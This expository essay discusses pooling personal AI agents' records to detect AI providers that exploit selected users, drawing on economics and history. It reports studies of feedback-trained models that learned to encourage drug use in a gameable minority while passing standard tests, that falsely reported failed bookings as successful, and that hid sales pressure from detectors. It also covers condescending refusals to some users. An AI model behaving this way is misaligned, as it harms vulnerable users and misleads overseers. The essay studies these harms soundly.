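# Users' AI agents pooling their experiences to monitor AI service providers

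## What one user cannot see about an AI provider

Companies that sell AI services deal with millions of people, but each person sees only their own conversations, prices and results. One proposed remedy is for people's personal AI agents to share records of how a service treated their users. Software would then search the combined records for people who got a worse deal. Volunteers have tried parts of this without agents, for instance by comparing the prices that the grocery service Instacart showed them, but a standing group of agents that watches an AI company is still a proposal.

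Here, a *provider* is a company, or the AI system it runs, that serves many users over a long time. A *user agent* is an AI assistant that acts for one person and can see that person's dealings with a provider. A *pool* is a group of user agents that share records of these dealings.

An airline passenger who can take either a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund asks the chat assistant on the airline's website which is better, adding that money is extremely tight. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this question on a language model, the kind of AI system behind such assistants. The model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. The researchers then told the model to promote the voucher, in instructions of the kind that a business writes and its customers never see. This time the model replied, "Considering how tight things are right now, I'd strongly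 suggest" the voucher. If one passenger asked before this change and another asked after it, and both followed the advice, the second would end up $270 worse off, and neither would have any reason to suspect it.

A user's *private history* is the record of their dealings with the provider, which other users cannot see. *Differential treatment* means giving different users different prices, quality, advice or access for the same request. Much of it is harmless. *Selective exploitation* is differential treatment that harms users chosen because they are unlikely to notice or retaliate.

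### The information gap

The provider holds every user's private history. It can also change the service for some users and watch what happens, which is how most large internet companies develop their products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such trial at Meta. The researchers trained versions of a chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that a user can attach to a reply, and randomly assigned real users to one of three versions. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart. The version trained most heavily to attract them raised the rate by 28%, to 0.128%.

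With a million prompts in each group, that works out to roughly 1,280 hearts for the new version and 1,000 for the old. If users liked the two versions equally, chance would produce a difference this large about four times in a billion. A single user who received a thousand replies would send, on average, one heart under the old version and 1.28 under the new. The provider could therefore be very confident of a change that no single user could notice. Meta also measured the new version as 16% less helpful than the baseline.

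Meta's researchers also had a predictor that takes a conversation and a reply and estimates the chance that the reply will get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the real changes in how often replies got hearts. These averages forecast how users as a group react to a version, and nothing in the paper suggests that Meta used the predictor to pick out individuals. But a provider that keeps records of complaints, refund demands and cancellations could use much the same method to train a predictor of who will complain.

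A user sees only their own history with a provider and can't compare it with anyone else's. Feeling well served is poor evidence of good service. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold, while participants still rated the advisers as helpful. Close reading of a single conversation works somewhat better. Jiang and colleagues trained software to separate replies that exploit a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk, and it was right 79% of the time from the reply alone. A browser extension could run such a detector for one customer without pooling data from others. The researchers also trained detectors to tell whether the business had ordered the assistant to push the customer. These scored above 93%, on a scale where 50% is guessing, when the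 assistant had no orders to conceal its aim. When it was also told to hide its aim and sound neutral, the score fell to between 53% and 61%. Training on examples of concealment raised that to 84% on the commercial models, so training can fix some of the weakness, at least for styles of concealment the auditor has seen before.

Published ratings and benchmark scores (results on standard tests) are averages, so they can hide bad treatment of a small group of users. Suppose 90% of a service's users are satisfied, and the provider then treats 2% of all users so badly that everyone in that group becomes dissatisfied. Overall satisfaction falls to 88.2%, a drop that a clumsy redesign could also cause. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), and 2% of 1.2 billion is 24 million people.

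Even this arithmetic is optimistic, because it assumes that people know when they have been served badly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could leave users with distorted beliefs, or with judgments and actions at odds with their own values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for this harm got more thumbs-up than average, so potentially harmful conversations can raise an assistant's average rating.

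### Four kinds of unequal treatment

Most unequal treatment is defensible, so a pool that raised an alarm at every difference would be useless. The clearest example is a service tier whose terms are disclosed. OpenAI offers its personal agents, called dots, to paying subscribers but not to people on its Free and Go plans, according to Sakshi Post's *OpenAI Dots*. Anyone can read the terms and choose a plan, so offering less at a lower price is not unfair to anyone. Mediasat also reports that OpenAI has temporarily raised the usage limits for dots, so two subscribers who compare different months may find a difference with an innocent cause.

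Random experiments are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes giving a candidate model to a small number of users before launch and tracking their ratings and usage. The users are chosen at random, so the trial singles nobody out, and a provider that never ran trials would release every change without first seeing how it affected users. This defence weakens as the possible harm grows. The people in Meta's third group were randomly given a less helpful chatbot, which is a small loss in casual chat but could be a serious one in medical advice.

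Some safety restrictions also depend on who the user is. OpenAI limits dots to adults. Sharma and colleagues argue that when a user is in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before autonomy, so the assistant should answer that user differently. Such restrictions are legitimate when they match the risk, but they do not always. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts an earlier test in which researchers put short biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. When the biography suggested little education, weak English or an origin outside the United States, three models of the time answered less accurately, withheld answers more often and were more likely to sound condescending. Such refusals look like caution, but a school science question does not become dangerous because of who asks it.

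Selective exploitation differs from all of these because the provider chooses people because they are unlikely to notice, complain or leave. One rough test is whether the practice would still work if the provider disclosed it. A provider can publish its tiers and age limits, and admit that it runs experiments, without defeating their purpose, but exploitation stops working once its target knows about it. The test is only rough because honest providers also have reasons to keep some details secret. Publishing the exact triggers of a safety rule would help people evade it, and participants who know the details of a running experiment may spoil it.

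A cheaper plan, a lottery, a safety filter and a decision to shortchange someone can all look identical to a user. Suppose someone happens to learn that a colleague asked the same question on the same afternoon and got a better answer. Any of the four would explain the difference, and so would chance, since a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on two tries. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how users were sorted, which becomes visible only across many users' histories. If the users who got worse answers are scattered evenly over the population, that suggests a lottery, but if they cluster among people who mentioned debt, the provider may be shortchanging them.

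Sometimes a model treats users differently even though nobody chose a rule telling it to. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) compared two models' answers to the same questions from users of different ethnicities and genders. In some applications, the answers changed on more than half of the questions. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models given a profile of the user left useful items out of their advice, and that the chance of an omission varied with gender, age and physical health. Users can't easily notice these omissions because they have never seen the full list.

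### How an AI system can learn to pick its targets

Differences like these are accidents of training, but training can also turn them into something closer to a strategy, even if the company never intended it. Many developers train their models to earn good ratings from users. This reinforces any method of earning them, including methods that work only on some people.

The standard demonstration is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and had it talk to users played by other language models, which gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They retrained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle. They built 28 variants of four situations, with about 128,000 opening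 prompts. In one situation, a user talks to a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. In another, the assistant tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the failure.

At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning willing to reward a harmful reply. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, and the booking assistant told users that failed bookings had gone through.

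The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing in users who rewarded good advice. The background notes hinted that some users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The two groups reward opposite replies, so a model scores highest overall by telling them apart. The result also held when the notes did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

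Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the model trained with 2% gameable users and the original. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs, did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

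Williams and colleagues tested all of this only in simulation, not with real people, and their model was small even then. Two later episodes show that ratings from real users can also teach a model bad habits. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The model began validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the new reward helped to weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its pre-launch tests had generally looked good and trial users had liked the model, though a few expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update within days. Meta's experiment with hearts had a milder effect. Its most heavily trained version said "bye" about four times as often as the baseline, because users tend to send hearts at the end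 of a conversation. Neither episode involved a susceptible minority, and OpenAI's flattery was conspicuous enough to come to light quickly.

The evidence on selectivity comes from laboratory tests of finished models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, and the rate rose in all 14 models tested. The airline case was one of 540 invented scenarios that Jiang and colleagues ran on 15 models. They paired customers who said money was tight, or that they felt anxious, with customers who said the opposite. The basic instruction named only the product to push, not anyone's weakness. Fourteen models pushed it, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to do so. In the nine open models, the instruction raised the rate of exploitative replies by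 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who were not.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the product in at most 2.1% of its replies, and the older GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to push it on users with money worries than on users without them. The newest Gemini model in the test was more likely to push it on users who were distressed or worried about money, by about 20 points in each case. Developers can therefore train out selective exploitation, but a customer can't tell whether they did. None of these studies caught a deployed assistant doing what the 2024 model did to 2% of its users, and the providers hold the histories that would show whether any do.

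### What personal agents can do in December 2026

Until recently, a pool would have depended on volunteers who saved their own receipts and chat logs. Consumer agents now have access to much of that material. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. It can connect to a person's email, calendar, payment, health and shopping apps, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). About six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had used it and that roughly a quarter of them did so daily, as Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reports. OpenAI's dots also launched in September, and on December 2 the company opened them to its $20-a-month plan worldwide. With permission, they read email, sign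 in to websites and pay for purchases that the user confirms. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, though far fewer may use dots.

These agents already compare records within one person's history. NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* describes a Houston retiree whose Muse found a receipt for two shirts in his inbox, next to an advertisement for the same shirts at a lower price. The agent suggested wording for a request to the store, and he got $54.11 back. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says a dot will catch an unexpected increase in an internet bill. Checking whether the neighbours' bills also rose would take the same skills, plus access to the neighbours' records. Zuckerberg has described a future network in which the agents of friends and family work on tasks together, according to Inc. Russia.

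That plan is not a pool for monitoring providers, and today's products are not close to being one. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each Muse runs on its own cloud computer, which no other user's agent can reach. This isolation protects users, but it also means agents could share records only through a channel that Meta builds or allows. Meta and OpenAI are among the providers that users would want a pool to monitor, which is one reason some proposals call for agents under the user's own control. The records are also sensitive. One user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission.

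Software could now collect and compare users' experiences, which no individual has the time or data to do. It is unclear whether a pool of agents, each with one user's private history, could recover enough of what the provider sees across users to expose treatment that no single user can see. It is also unclear whether providers, their rivals or the pool's own members would manipulate the pool once its findings cost someone money.

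## When shared reports give a provider reason to treat users well

A pool protects users only if the provider loses more from being exposed than it gains from exploiting them. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, mostly for shops, rulers and travelling merchants. Pools of user agents have only been proposed, so applying the theory to them is an extrapolation.

### From one customer's loss to everyone's

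Suppose a provider gains g by exploiting one user, for instance by steering them toward the worse of two products. If the user's history stays private, the provider risks only V, the profit it expected from that user's future business. Let q be the chance that the user notices and leaves. The provider then loses q × V on average, and it has a selfish reason to treat the user well only when this exceeds g. If g is $20 and q is 5%, V has to be above $400. At $5 of profit a month, the user would have to stay for nearly seven years to be worth that much.

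Many users are worth far less. V is close to zero for someone who needs the service once, and q is close to zero for someone who can't leave, such as an employee whose company chose the assistant. Being numerous doesn't protect these users either, because the provider gains or loses on each one separately. If cheating one short-term user is profitable, cheating a hundred thousand is a hundred thousand times as profitable.

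Shared reports make these bets depend on one another. A provider that exploits k users gains k × g, but the pool has a probability P(k) of gathering enough evidence to convince people. If it does, the provider loses a larger amount L, which can include business from users it never exploited. Exploitation becomes unprofitable on average when P(k) × L exceeds k × g, so the deterrent depends heavily on how quickly P(k) rises with the number of victims.

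### A worked example

In this invented example, a provider has 1,000,000 users and gains $20 from each one it exploits. The pool covers 10% of users, and a member's agent has a 5% chance of recognising the harm. Because a handful of complaints could be chance or error, people believe the charge only once the pool holds 20 reports. The provider then loses $2 million.

Each victim has a 0.5% chance of producing a report (10% × 5%), so k victims produce an average of λ = 0.005k reports. When many people each have a small, independent chance of reporting, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly i reports as e^(−λ) × λ^i / i!. Adding these probabilities for i = 20 and above gives P(k).

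| Users exploited | Average reports | Chance of 20 or more | Gain | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 3 million | $20,000 | under $1 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.35% | $40,000 | $6,900 |
| 2,400 | 12 | 2.1% | $48,000 | $42,600 |
| 2,500 | 12.5 | 3.1% | $50,000 | $61,200 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 12.5% | $60,000 | $250,000 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 53% | $80,000 | $1,060,000 |

Exploiting users is profitable up to about 2,400 victims and loses money above that. A provider that knew these figures would stop at around 1,870 victims, where its average profit peaks at about $34,000 and the odds of exposure are roughly 1 in 600. That is little for a company with a million users, but the provider can run many such schemes if the pool judges each one separately.

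The limit moves a long way with coverage and with the number of reports that people demand:

| Coverage | Reports needed | Exploitation pays up to about |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 36,000 users |
| 10% | 20 | 2,400 users |
| 50% | 20 | 400 users |
| 10% | 40 | 6,100 users |
| 10% | 10 | 800 users |
| 10% | 5 | 170 users |

Even if every user joined, the provider could still profitably exploit about 190 of them. If a single report were enough, each victim would cost the provider $10,000 on average (0.5% of $2 million) against a gain of $20, so exploiting even one person would lose money on average. Small-scale exploitation is profitable because the pool requires credible evidence. But a pool that dropped this requirement would punish honest providers for accidents.

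A bigger penalty would deter mass exploitation but do less to prevent exploitation on a small scale. With a $2 million loss from exposure, exploitation becomes profitable again beyond 100,000 victims, even though exposure is certain, because the gain then exceeds the loss. Cheating all million users would bring in $20 million. If exposure instead cost the provider $30 million, or $30 of future profit from every user, mass exploitation would never be profitable. But the provider could still profit from cheating up to about 1,800 users, compared with about 2,400 under the smaller penalty. Below about 1,800 victims, the pool almost never collects 20 reports, so the size of the penalty hardly matters.

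The example also assumes that agents notice harm independently, which is doubtful if many of them run on the same model and share its blind spots. In the extreme case, a scheme has a 5% chance of being visible to every agent and a 95% chance of being visible to none. The provider's average loss then never exceeds $100,000, so any scheme with more than 5,000 victims is profitable.

If punishment requires a certain number of accusations, offenders have a reason to stay just under that number, which can make accusations less informative. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models someone, such as an employer, who can commit offences against two people. Each potential victim decides whether to accuse, and a judge convicts if it is likely enough that at least one offence took place. When the punishment is severe, conviction takes two accusations,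 so the offender commits at most one offence. A victim can then infer that the other person probably has no offence to report and will not back them up. Because a failed accusation invites retaliation, real victims hold back, accusations carry little information, and offences stay common.

In the model, judging each accusation on its own evidence fixes this problem. A milder punishment partly fixes it, because a single accusation can then be enough to convict. A pool can rarely judge cases one by one, since a single user's history seldom reveals unequal treatment. But an agent that logs bad outcomes automatically does so whether or not anyone will support it, so victims' silence should be less of a problem than in a workplace. The offender still has an incentive to keep the number of victims low.

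### What the reputation theorems assume

The basic result on reputation comes from *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989). One long-lived player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but sees all earlier play. Suppose the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always does what it would most like to promise. A patient enough player then earns nearly as much as if it could make that promise binding.

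*Reputation Effects* (Mailath 2007) explains the logic with a firm that chooses high or low effort and customers who choose an expensive or a cheap product. The firm earns 2 per sale if it works hard and the customer buys the expensive product, 3 if it shirks on such a customer, and 1 if it shirks and the customer buys the cheap product. In a single sale the firm shirks, so the customer, expecting this, buys the cheap product and the firm earns 1. If the sales repeat in public and customers suspect that the firm may be a kind that always works hard, the firm can imitate that kind by always working hard. It then loses at most one sale's profit, when customers expect it to shirk, and they trust it after that. In the simplest equilibria (sets of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone), its average profit is therefore at least 2δ, where δ is the value today of a dollar at the next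 sale. If δ is 0.99, the firm earns an average of at least 1.98 per sale.

The argument depends on a public history, which users of an AI service do not have. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extended the result to noisy outcomes, provided that the outcomes statistically identify the conduct behind them. Pooled reports would have to meet that condition. Mailath notes, however, that reputation effects are temporary when customers see conduct imperfectly, because they eventually learn what kind of firm they are dealing with.

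The theorem also guarantees the firm's profits, but customers may benefit much less. In the model in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei 2023), each buyer sees only how often a seller cut corners in its last K sales. If K is large, the seller can cut corners once in every K sales and keep its customers. A buyer who sees one lapse in that record puts the chance of being the next victim at 1/K, which is too low to justify walking away. In this model, consumers do best when the record is short, because a single lapse then looks serious.

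The same reasoning weakens part of the worked example. Suppose the pool proves that a provider cheated 2,400 of its million users out of $20 each. A user who expects this to happen again would expect to lose about 5 cents on average, and almost nobody would give up a useful assistant over that. The provider loses its $2 million only if people decide it is less trustworthy in general, or care about the victims, or if a court or regulator acts on the evidence. If the pool published what kinds of users were harmed, as well as how many, the discovery would matter more to people who resemble the victims.

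Both reputation theorems assume the firm meets its customers one at a time, but an AI provider deals with all of them at once. In *Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1987) studied an established firm that fights several challengers simultaneously. They found conditions under which reputation works much as it does in sequence, and other cases in which adding opponents has a dramatically different effect. They also found that the firm is not always better off when challengers see every contest than when they are "informationally isolated" and see only their own. Some providers might welcome a pool because it lets them prove their good conduct, while others would earn more if their users stayed isolated.

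### Why communication matters

A second line of theory, on community enforcement, has no dominant firm. Many equal players meet in random pairs, and in each meeting both can cooperate or one can cheat the other. In the early 1990s Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed that such a community can stay honest even if members see only their own dealings and never talk. Anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating everyone, so cheating spreads, and the prospect of general collapse deters the first offence. Ellison noted that one "crazy" player who always cheated would start this spread anyway.

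*Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) models a community in which each person has a small chance of being a type who always cheats, people recognise their partners, and any two people meet only rarely. If members can't talk to each other, cooperation disappears as the population grows. Punishing everyone no longer works, so members have to punish individuals, which requires knowing who did what. But each action conveys only one bit, whether the person cooperated or cheated, and tracking N people takes on the order of N bits, so members of a large community learn who cheated too late for punishment to deter anyone.

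Ordinary talk restores cooperation. Before each interaction, partners exchange blacklists of people they believe have cheated, and they refuse to cooperate with anyone listed. News can then spread exponentially, reaching a million people in about 20 rounds if the number who know doubles each round. The simple blacklist is only approximately stable because it fails in the unlikely case that a large share of the population is bad, so Sugaya and Wolitzky needed a more complicated scheme to make the result exact.

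This result supports a pool's basic premise, that victims have to pass on specific information about who harmed them. Much of the difficulty in these models disappears when everyone deals with the same provider, because users only have to keep a record on one name and don't need to act against each other. But the models assume that victims always know they were harmed and that nobody can choose their victims. An AI provider can choose, and could concentrate on users outside the pool. In the worked example, 95% of members' agents also miss what happened. Speed of communication decides the outcome in Sugaya and Wolitzky's work, but it is a minor issue for software that shares a database, where the hard part is recognising the harm.

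All of these theorems assume a player who weighs gains against losses. That assumption fits a company better than an AI system that learned to behave badly in training. The model that learned to encourage harmful behaviour in 2% of its simulated users did so because their ratings rewarded it, not because anyone calculated g or L. A pool's findings would change such a system only if the company cared enough about them to retrain it.

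### When the provider can edit its record

Reputation fails almost completely if a long-lived provider can cheaply delete bad entries from its record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a firm that is either honest or opportunistic. An honest firm always supplies good quality and never deletes anything, while an opportunistic one can erase each bad sale for less than good quality would have cost, for example by offering the customer a gift card to remove a review or by threatening to sue. Customers see the surviving record but not how many entries are missing.

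An opportunist can protect its current standing by erasing bad entries from its record, so it will supply good quality only if its standing rises fast enough to make the effort worthwhile. But customers learn slowly, because no firm's record contains a bad entry and the only sign of honesty is a long record. If honest firms last for many years, a short record looks suspicious. When firms live long enough, this slow learning conflicts with the fast rise in standing that an opportunist needs, and the opportunist earns little more than it would if customers never trusted it, even if only a small fraction of firms are opportunists.

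Cooperation fares no better among equals who can edit their own records. In Pei's (2024) *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, randomly matched players choose which signals about their past others can see. Because a player who erases bad news can never become worse off than they are now, they cooperate only when it noticeably improves their standing, which can happen only a limited number of times. Players who live long enough reach the highest standing and then stop cooperating. Some cooperation survives at intermediate lifespans if players find it easier to cooperate with partners who don't cooperate.

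The paper about a single firm is closer to the case of monitoring an AI provider. Both papers depend on a gap in familiar review sites. Yelp shows how many ratings a restaurant received but not how many people ate there, so a missing review leaves no trace. Sellers on eBay get more than 99% positive reviews although many buyers are dissatisfied. Pei takes this as a sign that bad reviews are disappearing, though unhappy buyers may also stay silent. User agents could record every dealing, good or bad, so that a deleted entry would be noticeable. This works only if the provider has no control over the records, and a provider that also supplies the user's agent may well have some.

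### Merchants who pooled their complaints

Medieval traders faced a similar problem with rulers, who could promise foreign merchants safety and then rob a few of them. Each victim could do little except stay away. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds arose to make such promises believable. Of the models here, theirs is closest to the case of a provider with many users, because the ruler is a single powerful party who can choose whom to cheat.

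A later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, develops the argument as three games. In the first, a merchant knows only how the ruler treated him. That is enough to protect merchants while trade is small and each of them is valuable to the ruler. But once trade reaches its most efficient volume, the last few merchants add almost nothing to the ruler's income, so he can cheat them and lose very little. In the second game, word of mouth reaches perhaps ten people for every merchant cheated. The ruler can still cheat, because losing ten times as many of these merchants would barely reduce his income. Users on a free plan who warn a few friends are in a similar position.

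The third game adds a guild that tells all merchants when it discovers an abuse. In the model, the guild's chance of discovering abuse is at least as large as the share of merchants cheated. If the ruler cheats 1% of merchants, he saves 1% of the cost of protecting everyone but takes at least a 1% risk of losing all future trade. The percentages cancel, so he won't cheat as long as the average merchant's future trade is worth more to him than the cost of protecting that merchant for one season.

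With a threshold of 20 reports, that assumption fails when there are few victims. In the worked example, 1,000 victims are 0.1% of users, so a guild that met the assumption would have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing, while the pool's chance is about 1 in 3 million.

The chapter also describes cases in which collective pressure worked. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily charged Jewish traders a 10% tariff, though Islamic law set the rate at 5%. The traders sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and within a year he gave in. In 1261 wool buyers from five towns in and around Flanders agreed to stop trading with any English seller who cheated one of them, and appointed a man in each town to judge complaints.

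Telling every merchant about abuses was not always enough, because a boycott makes the remaining customers more valuable and the offender can offer them better terms. In 1280 German merchants joined the other foreign traders in leaving Bruges, which had been violating their privileges. They returned two years later after negotiations, but the city kept mistreating the Germans while respecting the better organised Italians and Spaniards. The German merchants' office in Bruges could not control traders in Germany, so its threats of a boycott were not credible. The German towns later learned to expel members who broke a boycott, as they did to Bremen during one against Norway. When they boycotted Bruges again in 1358, the city offered privileges to Cologne, but Cologne refused, and Bruges settled in 1360.

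A provider could fight a boycott in the same way, by offering discounts to users who come back. It is less clear whether a pool would need the power to punish those users. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (Harbord and von der Fehr, 2011) reworks the guild model and concludes that guilds had to be able to restrict membership but needed no internal enforcement.

Historians dispute how much of this private enforcement took place. The best-known case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, whom Avner Greif described as a coalition that shared news of dishonest agents and refused to hire them. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, went back to the merchants' letters and found traders using Jewish and Muslim courts. They argued that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work,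 although in the published version they accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts informally. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that the law played only a marginal part in relations between merchants and their agents. In *The Maghribi traders* he accused his critics of making their evidence look more extensive than it was, for instance by citing one legal case 13 times in 16 footnotes.

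Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, raised a similar objection about the trade fairs of medieval France, where they found that public authorities enforced contracts. The dispute does not affect the models' mathematics, but it weakens the historical claim that reputation alone was enough to make traders keep their agreements. A pool whose findings could also serve as evidence in court would have stronger historical precedent than one that relied on customers to stop using a provider.

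### Who bothers to report

A report mostly helps other people. Someone who has lost $20 and spends half an hour documenting it does not get the $20 back. Their report also changes the outcome only if exactly 19 other reports have come in, which has a probability of 1.6% when the provider exploits 2,400 users. Members can therefore be tempted to leave reporting to others. If only one in ten members whose agents recognise the harm reports it, there are as few reports as if coverage had fallen from 10% to 1%, and the provider can profitably exploit about 36,000 people.

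Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modelled this problem in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, drawing on the Champagne fairs. Traders in the model never meet the same partner twice and know nothing of each other's past, so without an institution everyone cheats. The model then adds a judge, the "law merchant", who keeps records but can't force anyone to pay. Before a deal, a trader can pay the judge to check whether the partner has unpaid judgments. A trader who does this and is then cheated can pay again to bring a complaint. The cheat compensates the victim because an unpaid judgment on file would end his future trade.

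Each of these steps costs the trader who takes it and benefits the others, so traders would tend to skip them. The system therefore lets traders complain only if they checked their partner's record first, which means a trader who wants protection has to pay his share of maintaining the system's information. Compensation must be large enough to deter cheating and make complaints worthwhile, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay than leave the market. In one of the paper's examples, cheating is seven times as profitable as an honest deal, and a complaint costs three deals' profit. Traders still deal honestly in that example if they value the next deal at least 90% as much as the present one.

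Automatic reporting would remove much of the effort of complaining. An agent that already has the receipt and the chat log can file a report with very little work, and the user decides once, when joining, instead of after every bad experience. The agent could also report losses too small for a person to bother with, and log ordinary dealings to show what normal treatment looks like.

Users would then be tempted to free-ride by staying out of the pool. Members give up some privacy and may pay a fee, while outsiders benefit from the same deterrence as long as the provider can't tell who belongs. One remedy, based on the law merchant's rule, is to let only agents that contribute records ask the pool how their own user's treatment compares. This would get agents to contribute records more easily than it would get them to examine their users' dealings closely. Close examination takes computing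 time, and most of the benefit goes to other people. A member could therefore contribute every receipt but set the agent to check as little as possible, which would lower the 5% recognition rate on which the deterrent depends.

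## How a pool of user agents would work

The idea of software that records how a company treats many customers predates today's AI agents. In *Algorithmic Consumers*, Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017) imagined programs that would choose, negotiate and buy on people's behalf. They argued that if a program saved the transaction histories of all its users, suppliers would gain less from shortchanging a customer on a one-time deal. This is the argument that a pool would deter mistreatment, but they made it in a single sentence and didn't propose a design.

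They wrote more about buying groups, in which programs merge many customers' orders into one. A seller that can't tell the customers apart can't charge a law professor more than a student for the same book. This prevents unequal treatment instead of detecting it, but the student may lose a discount. It would also suit AI assistants poorly, because people want individual answers from them.

### Agents that answer to their users

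Another legal scholar, Rory Van Loo, has focused on the institutions that such software would need. *Rise of the digital regulator* doubted that travel websites and other online advisers police markets well without government involvement. *Digital Market Perfection* surveyed the legal battles over data access, deception and exit from contracts, which determine how far automated assistants can help people switch. *Consumer Agents* (Van Loo, 2026) traces the shortage of help for consumers to the 1930s, when the US Congress strengthened unions to help workers and stockbrokers to help investors, but passed a consumer law that mentioned no helpers. Van Loo argues that agents could now fill that gap cheaply, and that one of their uses is to organise individuals into a collective, as a union does.

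In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect the companies that dominate search, shopping and messaging to supply most AI agents, because those companies already have the users, the data and large AI investments to recover. Such a "platform agent" would have intimate data about its user but act for the company. They propose a user-controlled "agent advocate" instead, which would act only for its user and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

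Users' agents would still need matchmaking services to find sellers. Kapoor and colleagues argue that agents could watch those matchmakers for predatory activity better than people can, and could switch to better ones. They also say that users seldom act together against a platform because it takes too much effort, and suggest that agents could do some of the coordinating. But they don't describe agents sharing records, and without shared records each agent sees only its own user's results.

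The paper calls for broad public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, since a company can withdraw a model that others depend on. It also calls for open standards, including credentials that show what an agent is and who answers for it, and for regulators to stop platforms from shutting out rival agents. Open standards matter especially to a pool because, without them, agents from different makers could not read one another's records.

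Kapoor and colleagues also answer objections, including that agents may never become reliable enough to matter. They reply that preparing would be justified even if only some of the expected harm occurred. This objection has weakened now that millions of people have used Meta's Muse. But Muse's popularity strengthens a different objection, that people may prefer a platform's agent because it is more convenient.

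Building advocates that stay loyal may also be impossible. Nobody has fully solved how to make an AI system serve the person it works for, and a company that begins on the users' side has the same profit motive as any other. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. Kapoor and colleagues concede that these obstacles are serious, but reply that their three measures would help and that agents can weaken network effects, the advantage a service gains from having many users. For example, an agent that reads every messaging app makes it easier to leave the biggest one. The argument about network effects is weaker for a pool, because a pool has network effects of its own. It detects more when it covers more users, so people have a reason to join the largest one, and its operator could then become hard to replace.

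They claim only that advocates would reduce the harm from platform agents. They accept that advocates would not stop criminals from misusing agents, prevent agents from colluding or protect jobs.

In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", and that people could be locked in to one company's agents if they can't move their data. A pool would also need users to be able to move their data.

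Most existing tools serve one user at a time. *AudAgent* (2025) checks whether a person's AI agent handles data according to its privacy policy. CLAUDETTE, a project begun at the European University Institute, trained software to flag potentially unfair clauses in online terms of service. Every customer can read those terms, so the software doesn't need anyone's private history.

*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested what a user's agent gains from remembering. In a simulated market, platforms recommended products and the agent ranked their offers. A third of the platforms exaggerated by praising products selectively and playing down their limits, and these platforms won 73–78% of the top positions. In a second version, the agent compared each platform's claims with the user's review after a purchase and kept the results. The exaggerators' share then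 fell to 36–41%, close to their one-third share of the platforms, and users more often bought the product that suited them.

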